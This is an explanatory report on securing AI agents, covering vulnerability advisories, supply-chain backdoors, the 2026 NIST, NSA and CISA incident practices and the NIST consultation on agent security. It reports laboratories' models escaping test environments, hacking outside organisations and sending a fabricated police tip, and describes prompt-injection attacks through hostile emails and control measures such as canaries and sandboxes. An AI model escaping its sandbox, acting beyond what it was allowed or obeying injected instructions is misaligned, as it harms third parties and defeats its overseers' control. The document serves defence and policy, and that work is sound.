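A flaw enters this count only if somebody finds it, reports it and gets it published, so the projects with the most flaws listed aren't necessarily the least secure. Popular projects attract more people who look for flaws, and projects that welcome reports receive more of them. In the disclosure study, Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, was one of the nine vendors that actively encouraged AI reports. A rival with no advisories might have better code, or its maintainers might fix flaws without telling anyone.

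A minor bug and a complete takeover also count equally toward the total. A reviewer choosing between two agents would learn more by reading the advisories to see how long the maintainers took to release a fix and whether the same mistake came back later. A project with 20 advisories and quick fixes may be a safer choice than one with no advisories and no security contact.

An advisory can also help people who have never installed the product. For example, CVE-2026-22708 concerned Cursor's list of commands that the agent could run without asking the user. An attacker who had tampered with the agent's environment could make a command on the list do something harmful, and the user would not see the one prompt that might have stopped the attack. Any team that auto-approves "harmless" commands can check whether its own agent has the same weakness.

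Frequent releases make it hard to keep up with security advisories. Seven of the projects in OWASP's survey released updates at least daily, and trycua/cua averaged one every eight hours. At that rate, about 90 versions come out in the month after an advisory. People can't compare that many versions by hand, so a team whose agents are updated this often needs software that matches new advisories against what it has installed.

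### How a warning spreads, and whom it misses

Advisories deal with mistakes in legitimate software. When software is malicious, someone other than its maker has to warn users. For example, the publisher of postmark-mcp, an MCP server for email, released fifteen clean versions, which gave people reason to trust it, and then added a line of code that stole data. Researchers caught the change and identified the server as the first malicious MCP server found in real use. OWASP included the case in its June 2026 report, and Help Net Security's article brought it to people who may never read OWASP's reports.

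The warning reached more readers at each step, but none of these steps was a direct message to the people who had installed the package and needed it most. A team that had reviewed the server before installing it would have found nothing wrong, and an automatic update could then have replaced the clean version with the malicious one. To find out which of its computers run an affected package, a company needs a list of its installed MCP servers, which a scanner such as Agent Scan can help produce, and someone who checks new warnings against that list. After removing the server, the company still has to work out what passed through it while the malicious version was running.

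The LiteLLM backdoor left much less time for a warning. The malicious release was available for about three hours in March 2026, and people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times. Many users of agent frameworks such as CrewAI and DSPy wouldn't have recognised the name LiteLLM in a warning, because the framework had installed it for them.

The attack had started in other projects in February, when an automated program called hackerbot-claw exploited badly configured build systems on GitHub. In March the program reached LiteLLM's publishing credentials through a compromised set-up of Trivy, a security scanner from Aqua Security. A detailed public account of the February attacks could have prompted other maintainers to check their build systems, although nobody can know whether that would have protected LiteLLM's credentials.

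Teams can rely less on fast warnings by waiting a day or two before they install a new release. This would have avoided the LiteLLM backdoor. But it would also delay urgent fixes, so a sensible rule would exempt releases that an advisory recommends.

### When the laboratory's own agent is the intruder

In 2026, AI laboratories had to report a different kind of failure, one with no outside attacker. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their own models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have gone unreported.

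A co-founder of the security company Mitiga estimates in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions between July and October. He counts more than 80 when he includes other documented cases. About half of the incidents affected outside parties, including Hugging Face, Australia's Medicare portal and 15 systems that installed a malicious package.

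Some causes were mundane. In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Before testing an agent with dangerous tools, any builder, not just a frontier lab, should try to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails.

The same article gives three delays, which measure different things:

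| Event | Delay | What happened at the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July | 72 days | The tip came to light |
| OpenAI's breach in Australia | 84 days | OpenAI notified Australia |
| Gemini's breach of three companies in May | About four months | Google confirmed it |

Readers can't use the table to rank the companies by honesty. A company can't disclose what it doesn't know its agent did, so a long delay may reflect poor monitoring, slow investigation or reluctance to speak. Only the Australian figure clearly measures the time until the victim heard from the developer. The figures also come from one security executive's summary, so anyone using them to criticize a particular laboratory should first check that laboratory's own report.

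Sometimes the victim of an attack by AI agents learns of it before the agents' developer does. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and coverage in *Fortune* date the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

If a breach is reported late, the logs that record it may already have been deleted. The TechRadar article describes 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. With that limit, an organisation that heard about a breach after 84 days would have six days to save its records from the day of the attack, and after four months they would be gone. Companies can guard against late notice from a laboratory by keeping the logs of their login systems and cloud accounts for longer.

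It also matters who investigates. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test models and examine incidents. The critics ask why the laboratories don't hire established incident-response firms. Those firms have more experience of tracing break-ins, but the research groups know more about why a model might have acted as it did, so a serious incident probably needs both. Readers of any report should know who paid for the investigation and what records the investigators could see.

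### The October 2026 practices

The US government responded on 16 October with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), in which NIST, NSA and CISA recommend ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI, because a recent executive order told US agencies to use the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

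The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say the practices "may also apply to deployers". They define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, and a near-miss as an event that could easily have become a control incident.

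The agencies do not count an agent's action as "uninstructed" if the agent was following a prompt injection, because an adversary directed it. The hostile email that steals private mail would therefore not be a control incident, but an agent that forwarded the same mail on its own initiative could be. The distinction helps in finding the cause, since an attack and a model's own misbehaviour need different investigations, though the damage to the person whose mail leaked is the same. The email attack can still be a cybersecurity incident, for which NIST has separate guidance.

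The early practices include familiar advice, such as least privilege and strict limits on network access, but also expecting agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the later ones. Developers should place decoys, known as canaries, that raise an alarm if an agent touches something outside its limits. After an incident, they should keep the model, its environment and its rejected tool calls for investigators. Before restarting, they should check that the new controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions.

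A company with an ordinary email assistant could copy that last step with little effort. If it logged the tool calls that leaked the mail, it can replay them against the new mail gateway to see whether the gateway blocks them.

The National Law Review article is wrong to call the document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about the risks of agents, because the Five Eyes agencies had published their guide to adopting agents in May. The article is more persuasive when it predicts that lawyers and insurers will use the new definitions to judge whether a company behaved reasonably, even though the practices are voluntary.

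### What the practices offer to victims

Mitiga's co-founder objects that the document is written for laboratories and leaves out the organisations affected by their agents. None of the victims he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also points out that the document's list of layers for developers to monitor covers the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network, but omits login systems and access tokens. A deployed agent acts through these and cannot control their logs.

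He is right about the audience, but the practices also cover victims. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to create channels for affected third parties to report incidents. According to National Law Review, developers should also notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including organisations it only used to reach its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their response teams. These steps would have helped most of the victims on his list.

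The victims don't get advice on their own response. The developer can revoke only the credentials it controls, so a victim has to cancel the agent's access to the victim's systems and search for anything the agent left behind. TechRadar's contributor recommends both. He also advises companies to make sure that a laboratory can find them. A published security contact would help laboratories reach affected companies, and would also help researchers reach vendors like the 96 that the researcher could not contact.

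The practices set no fixed deadline for telling the public, but developers should share details as early as feasible, where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. New York's RAISE Act is stricter, giving developers 72 hours to report incidents involving frontier models, and a Senate bill would set the same limit for security incidents at the Pentagon's big AI suppliers. A deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident would not have helped with the fabricated police tip, because nobody noticed it for 72 days. Reports to a regulator also may not reach the victim.

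Other guides are closer to what an ordinary company needs. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, wrote its incident-response guidance for a broad range of people in organisations that deploy and operate AI, including security chiefs and response teams. The guidance sets out key perspectives but deliberately omits a list of best practices, so those teams still have to write their own procedures. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes sample playbooks for defenders, including one on detecting prompt injection through several channels. That playbook is a better starting point for the company with the hostile email than the US document, which treats this kind of attack as outside its scope.

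### Incident databases and sharing bodies

Anyone can learn from earlier incidents by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection with contributions from journalists, users and researchers. Editors review each entry by hand and add categories. Piao and colleagues extracted 1,130 incidents through December 2024 and linked 320 of them to companies in their study. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of those, and misinformation 15%.

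The database is less useful for someone securing an email assistant. It depends heavily on media reports, so it is skewed towards visible failures that make good stories and may omit flaws that vendors fix quietly. Advisories give better technical detail, but they describe flaws in products and often don't record whether anyone was harmed.

Members of an information-sharing centre exchange warnings in confidence, so a company can describe an attack before it has a fix and without naming itself in public. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a centre devoted to AI, and respondents to NIST's 2026 consultation on agents also proposed sharing bodies.

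The US already has some parts of a system for sharing these reports. CISA works with private companies through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour exercise in which participants responded to a simulated attack on an AI system and looked for ways to share information. The October practices also call for developers to voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA. Near-miss reports are especially valuable because they reveal a weak control before anyone gets hurt. But developers outside government will benefit only if the agencies publish what they learn.

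NIST plans a wider exchange through a "community of interest" on incident management, in which organisations would discuss lessons and rehearse responses, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The agency also intends to update its main incident-response guide. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The second part could reach the ordinary deployers whom the October document mentions only briefly.

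The plans follow a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. In their slides for the event, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted the Action Plan's call to add AI to existing incident-response practice. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants asked for common reporting formats and consistent terms. These formats and terms may matter more than another database, since the published guides already use several different names for the email attack.

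Participants also discussed contract terms that would require vendors to report incidents. A company could ask for these now, for example by requiring the vendor to notify it within a set number of days, preserve the agent's logs and share the relevant ones.

The agent's maker can see which tool calls the model wrote, but often only the customer can see what those calls did to its systems, so some lessons will remain unknown unless customers publish them. However, companies have reasons to stay quiet, including legal ones. National Law Review recommends that companies run incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, which can keep the findings out of court. A company that follows this advice could still publish a short technical account of the hostile text, the permissions the agent had and the control that later stopped the same attack, but it would have to plan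 for that before the investigation began.

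## Checking what is agreed: answers to the US government's 2026 consultation

Companies that don't disclose their own security incidents are often willing to recommend practices to a government. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked developers, deployers and security researchers how to secure AI agents, and promised to publish their replies online. Dozens of organisations answered the same questions, so comparing their replies helps show which practices they agree on and where they use the same words without agreeing.

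### What NIST asked

The consultation ran from 8 January to 9 March. NIST grouped its questions under five topics: the threats to agents, the practices that reduce them, ways to assess a particular agent, ways to restrict and monitor the environments where agents act, and what governments and researchers should do next. It asked about agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves and excluded the use of agents for cyberattacks.

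Some of NIST's questions were practical, such as how well developers can undo an agent's unwanted actions and what information the maker of a model should give to a company that builds an agent on it. NIST also asked about people who deal with somebody else's agent, such as those who receive an email it wrote.

Other questions encouraged certain answers. The first asked which threats are "unique" to agents, and the introduction had named least privilege as a practice organisations use. Filers who replied that agents bring new threats and that least privilege still matters were partly repeating what they had just read.

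### Who answered

The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, puts the number of substantive comments at over 80 in its guide to the filings, *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026). The guide links to filings with docket numbers as high as 535, so NIST probably received several hundred submissions in all. The abstract of NIST's own summary gives no total.

Wallsten and Oh Lam list about 70 organisations. They include AI developers such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, security companies, consultancies, defence contractors, and at least ten trade associations. The list includes only a few university groups and one state regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency. A few respondents are from outside the US, including Ericsson, Hitachi and the Japanese branch of an international standards committee.

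The list omits Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and a filing by two industry coalitions, described in Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. A missing name doesn't prove that an organisation didn't file. OWASP and CoSAI are missing, for example, although filers cited OWASP's top-ten lists.

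Even so, the respondents are mostly organisations that can pay someone to write to a government. People who maintain an MCP server alone have no obvious representative among them, and neither do people whose data an agent has leaked. These groups are the most likely to know which advice is too demanding to follow and what happens when it fails.

### Where the filers agreed

In May, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats, that security concerns hold back their adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. Commenters saw several roles for government, including advising on implementation, helping with information sharing, and promoting standards.

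The point about adapting old principles is the most useful to a builder. For example, an ordinary mail log records which account sent a message and when. If an AI assistant sent the message, an investigator also needs to know what text the model had read beforehand, because the instruction to send it may have come from a stranger's email. Partnership on AI, Splunk and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) all told NIST that standards for this kind of record are underdeveloped.

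Wallsten and Oh Lam found more specific agreement in the filings. They say filers agreed that indirect prompt injection is the top threat and rejected the idea that a model's refusal can serve as a control. Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum all wanted at least one layer of enforcement that follows fixed rules and sits outside the model.

The Frontier Model Forum's support counts for more than the others' because the Forum represents leading AI developers, who would benefit if customers believed that a model could protect itself. Elastic and CrowdStrike sell security software, so their support is less surprising. The agreement also rests on narrower evidence than readers might expect from the number of filers. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, pointed to adaptive attacks that beat defences more than 90% of the time. That figure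 probably comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, the paper that many practitioners already rely on.

Filers most often recommended least privilege, sandboxing and supervision of the agent while it runs. Several also wanted a way to reverse an agent's actions. Elastic proposed that a company's security team learn how each agent normally behaves, isolate any that looks suspicious and roll back what it did. A rollback can restore a changed calendar entry but can't undo the theft of private mail.

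### Extending old frameworks or writing new ones

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the most common request was for NIST to extend its existing publications. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, CSET and two trade associations were among those who made it. For example, NIST could add an overlay to SP 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay selects and adjusts the controls for one kind of system. NIST had proposed overlays for AI, including agents, in August 2025, so filers were partly asking it to finish work it had already started.

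The main reason to extend these documents is that companies and their auditors already use them, and a separate framework for agents would duplicate much of their work. Cybersecurity Dive reports that industry groups also asked NIST to show how any new guidance corresponds to its older publications. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, added that blanket rules could hinder useful products without making anyone much safer. Its members would bear the cost of such rules, which explains why the argument came up so often, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

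In Wallsten and Oh Lam's account, few filers wanted an entirely new regime, but several wanted things that the old documents lack. Anthropic and Microsoft both said that federal definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. For example, if the email assistant forwarded private mail under a valid login, an investigator looking for a break-in may not find one.

Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for a database of AI vulnerabilities modelled on the CVE system. Researchers at Princeton wanted standard tests of reliability, arguing that critical infrastructure needs systems that work between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would fail about once a day at 99.9% and about once every 100 days at 99.999%.

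All of these could appear in an "extension" of the existing frameworks. Filers who ask for an extension may want anything from a few extra paragraphs to new definitions and tests that take years to write, so they agree less than they seem to.

### Containers or virtual machines

Filers agreed on sandboxing, but a sandbox can be either a container or a virtual machine. A container separates a program from others on the same computer, but they all share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to files and hardware. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own kernel.

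Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told NIST to prefer virtual machines to containers because containers share the host's kernel. If an agent runs hostile code that exploits a flaw in that kernel, the code can escape the container and reach everything else on the machine. In a virtual machine, the code would have to break through another layer first.

Containers usually start faster and use less memory than virtual machines, and a developer who runs dozens of short tests an hour will notice the difference. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by staff members Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, mentions a "tightly controlled container" as one option for agents that run on a user's own computer, but doesn't claim that it is as strong as a virtual machine.

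The right sandbox depends on what the agent runs. Cognition's argument is strong for an agent that downloads and runs unfamiliar code, especially if other customers' data is on the same host. The choice hardly matters for the email assistant, because its mail account is outside either kind of sandbox.

### How an agent should prove who it is

That makes the agent's credentials more important than its sandbox in many products, and filers disagreed more about credentials. Fisher and Galluzzo say it is common for people to give an agent their own password. The service then can't tell the agent from its user, so its logs will show that the user deleted a file even if the agent did it.

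Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others told NIST that each agent should have its own identity, with credentials that permit only certain actions and that the owner can cancel within moments. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam's summary, the respondents' other proposals differ. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed an Agent Name Service based on domain names. Ericsson would treat agents as new insiders in a company and trust no request just because it comes from inside the network. The HAI.AI project would have agents sign their messages cryptographically.

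A single agent could use several of these at once. But a mail service has to decide which proof of identity to accept, and a developer who picks the wrong one may have to rebuild the agent's login.

The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose standards many websites use for logins, described a more basic gap between the detailed answers agents need and what identity systems, which are still maturing, can provide. A developer might want a system to check whether an agent may send a particular file to a particular person, when the system can confirm only that the user logged in that morning.

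Delegation widens the gap. The email assistant might ask a travel agent to book a flight, and the travel agent might pass the payment to a third agent. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* warns that human oversight diminishes at each step, which raises the question of who is accountable for the result. Giving each agent an identity would show which one paid, but not whether the user wanted the flight.

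NIST ran a second consultation on these questions through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples of security technology. It began in February 2026 with NCCoE's concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Among other things, NCCoE asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task. A permanent identity helps an investigator trace an agent's behaviour over months, but one that expires with the task is of little use to anyone who steals it.

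Fisher and Galluzzo argue in their post that existing standards are a good starting point, such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a user give an application limited access without sharing a password. One reader commented that identity management can't simply be extended to agents, because permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. A commenter from the company Hushmesh wanted a new cryptographic foundation, which the company has spent several years working on.

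### Four assistants that all follow least privilege

Stating a principle can hide these disagreements. Suppose four teams each build an email assistant, and all tell NIST that they follow least privilege. A user asks each assistant to send the March invoice to the accountant. The inbox also contains a hostile email with instructions to forward private mail to a stranger.

| What the team builds | What the assistant can do | What happens if it obeys the hostile email | Main cost |
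|---|---|---|---|
| A token that expires after an hour | Read and send any mail during that hour | The stranger receives the mail | The user has to renew access |
| The same token, with the assistant in a virtual machine | Read and send any mail, but not open other files on the computer | The stranger receives the mail | More memory and a slower start |
| A token that can only read until the user approves a message | Read any mail and send what the user approves | The user has to notice the wrong address | Interruptions |
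| A new permission for each task | Open invoices and send one message to the accountant | The mail service refuses the stranger's address | Open-ended requests fail |

Each team removed some access that the task didn't need. The first team limited how long the access lasts, and the second what else the assistant can access. Only the fourth team's change stops this attack even if the user isn't paying attention.

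The tools for the fourth design are starting to appear. Fisher and Galluzzo mention Rich Authorization Requests, an addition to OAuth that can describe a permission in much more detail than "send mail". But it is hard to decide on the permission in advance. If the user says "do what Amy asks in her email", nobody knows what access the assistant needs until it has read the email.

NCCoE's concept paper recognised this problem. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains that an agent's behaviour may change as it gathers information, which makes it hard to set the minimum access in advance. NCCoE therefore asked whether permissions should adapt in real time. That would let the assistant do what Amy asks, but an attacker could then send an email designed to make the system grant more access. A builder who allows permissions to change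 needs fixed limits on those changes.

### How much human approval to require

ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta all wanted human approval to depend on the stakes, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a contract for $1 million with no checkpoint. Hardly anyone would object to a checkpoint there, but it is harder to decide whether to require approval for smaller, more frequent actions, such as replying to a customer or sending a calendar invitation to someone outside the company.

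The argument for asking for approval more often is accountability, because the company can then show that somebody with authority agreed to an action. Fisher and Galluzzo argue for asking less often because developers reported approval fatigue in surveys. They compare this fatigue to a known attack in which the attacker sends someone login requests until they approve one, and they point out that reflexive approvals undermine the accountability they were meant to provide.

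Fisher and Galluzzo suggest approved "flight plans" as one possible answer. The user agrees to a set of actions at the start, much as in the plan-then-execute pattern. They also warn about agents that ask for information instead of permission. MCP lets a server ask the user for more details during a task, and a malicious or careless server could use this to request a password. The protocol's documentation warns against this but can't prevent it.

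A threshold for each action also misses harm that builds up. If a company requires approval for payments above $10,000, an agent could make 50 payments of $9,000 without approval. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends that CAISI study "risk budgets", which would cap the total exposure over a long task. It also wants a way to measure how far an agent has drifted from what its user intended. The budget is much easier to build because a user's intentions are harder for software to measure than a payment total.

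### Whether the guidance would suit only large firms

ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the resources of a giant cloud company. Guidance based on that assumption could shut out small developers. For example, a company with an overnight security team could follow a rule that every agent needs constant monitoring, but a developer working alone would have to buy a monitoring service or ignore the rule.

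Wallsten and Oh Lam say ACT was the only filer to raise the effect on competition directly. They don't think large firms have captured the process so far, because the filers sell many different parts of an agent and no single filer could dictate the result. They give no market figures to support this, and a process can favour large firms as a group even if none of them controls it.

Their stronger point is that if NIST adopts one company's approach to agent identity, every other company has to adapt its products to that approach. Most trade associations asked for voluntary guidance, but courts, insurers and government buyers may hold companies to it anyway. A small developer could then be unable to sell anything without following the guidance, even though it is officially voluntary.

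NIST could reduce the burden by publishing reference implementations, which are working examples that developers can copy. Cybersecurity Dive lists these among the industry groups' requests. A small team could start from a tested example instead of paying a consultant to interpret a principle. Disagreements about least privilege would also be much harder to hide in working code.

### Why the filings are weak evidence of what people do

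Many filers recommended what they sell. Okta sells identity management and asked for agent identities, and GoDaddy's naming scheme would give people another reason to own a domain name. The answers to NCCoE's concept paper have the same problem. *Comments on Concept Paper* (SpruceID, 2026) introduces the company as a builder of digital identity infrastructure. *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026) describes both 1Password's advice to NIST and the agent identity system that the password company is developing.

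Companies that recommend what they sell may be sincere. They often build a product because they believe the problem is serious, and they may know more about it than anyone else. But ten identity companies that recommend agent identities share a commercial interest, so their answers are not ten independent pieces of evidence. A reader learns more when filers argue against their own interest, as the Frontier Model Forum did.

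The consultation's rules also discouraged candour. NIST said it would post every relevant comment without redaction and told people to leave out confidential business information. A company that reported failures of its sandbox would have revealed them to its customers and competitors as well as to NIST.

NIST asked how widely developers had adopted existing guidelines, but the answers are only companies' descriptions of themselves or their impressions of others. The filers strongly supported least privilege, yet two other sources show little sign of it in practice. Fisher and Galluzzo, who drew on comments to NCCoE and conversations with the industry, report that people often leave agents' keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Permission declarations were also rare in the study of public agent configurations.

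Agreement also doesn't show that a measure works, because everyone could be wrong, especially if they have all read the same few papers. The adaptive attacks on AgentDojo are better evidence for enforced controls than any number of filings. NIST would learn more from its next consultation if it asked filers how many of their agents use each measure and required the kind of evidence that [un]prompted asks its speakers for.

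### What NIST has done since

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, while the consultation was still open. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists three priorities: industry-led standards, community-developed open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST presented the initiative partly as a way to strengthen US leadership in AI.

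ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after the executive order on official language. NIST's recent pages use "SI" where older ones use "AI", so a search for "AI agent" may miss them.

The most progress has been on identity. On 27 October, NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities, written by three of its staff and Tom Clancy of MITRE. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity separate from its user's but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to cancel, and it should be unable to alter the record of what it did. The principles also distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and enforced controls are based on the same distinction.

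The principles settle the argument about shared passwords, at least for NIST, but leave open what to build. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology can't fully meet every principle. NCCoE plans to demonstrate possible designs and then publish a practice guide with example implementations, which would provide some of the working examples industry groups requested. NCCoE will build them with commercial products, so Wallsten and Oh Lam's concern about favouring particular designs will apply to its choices.

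A team shouldn't wait for that guide, because NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives no date for the final version. The page links to a summary of the responses to NCCoE's concept paper, which numbered more than 600 according to Biometric Update, but it still describes a "potential" project and invites comments on a rolling basis.

NIST has also taken up two of the complaints about incidents. The October incident practices partly address the one from Anthropic and Microsoft, and the planned update to NIST's incident-response guide could address it further. MeriTalk reports that NIST may also revise its guidance on logs to cover the evidence investigators need from AI systems. That would help fill the gap that Splunk and others described, but NIST has so far promised only to examine the subject.
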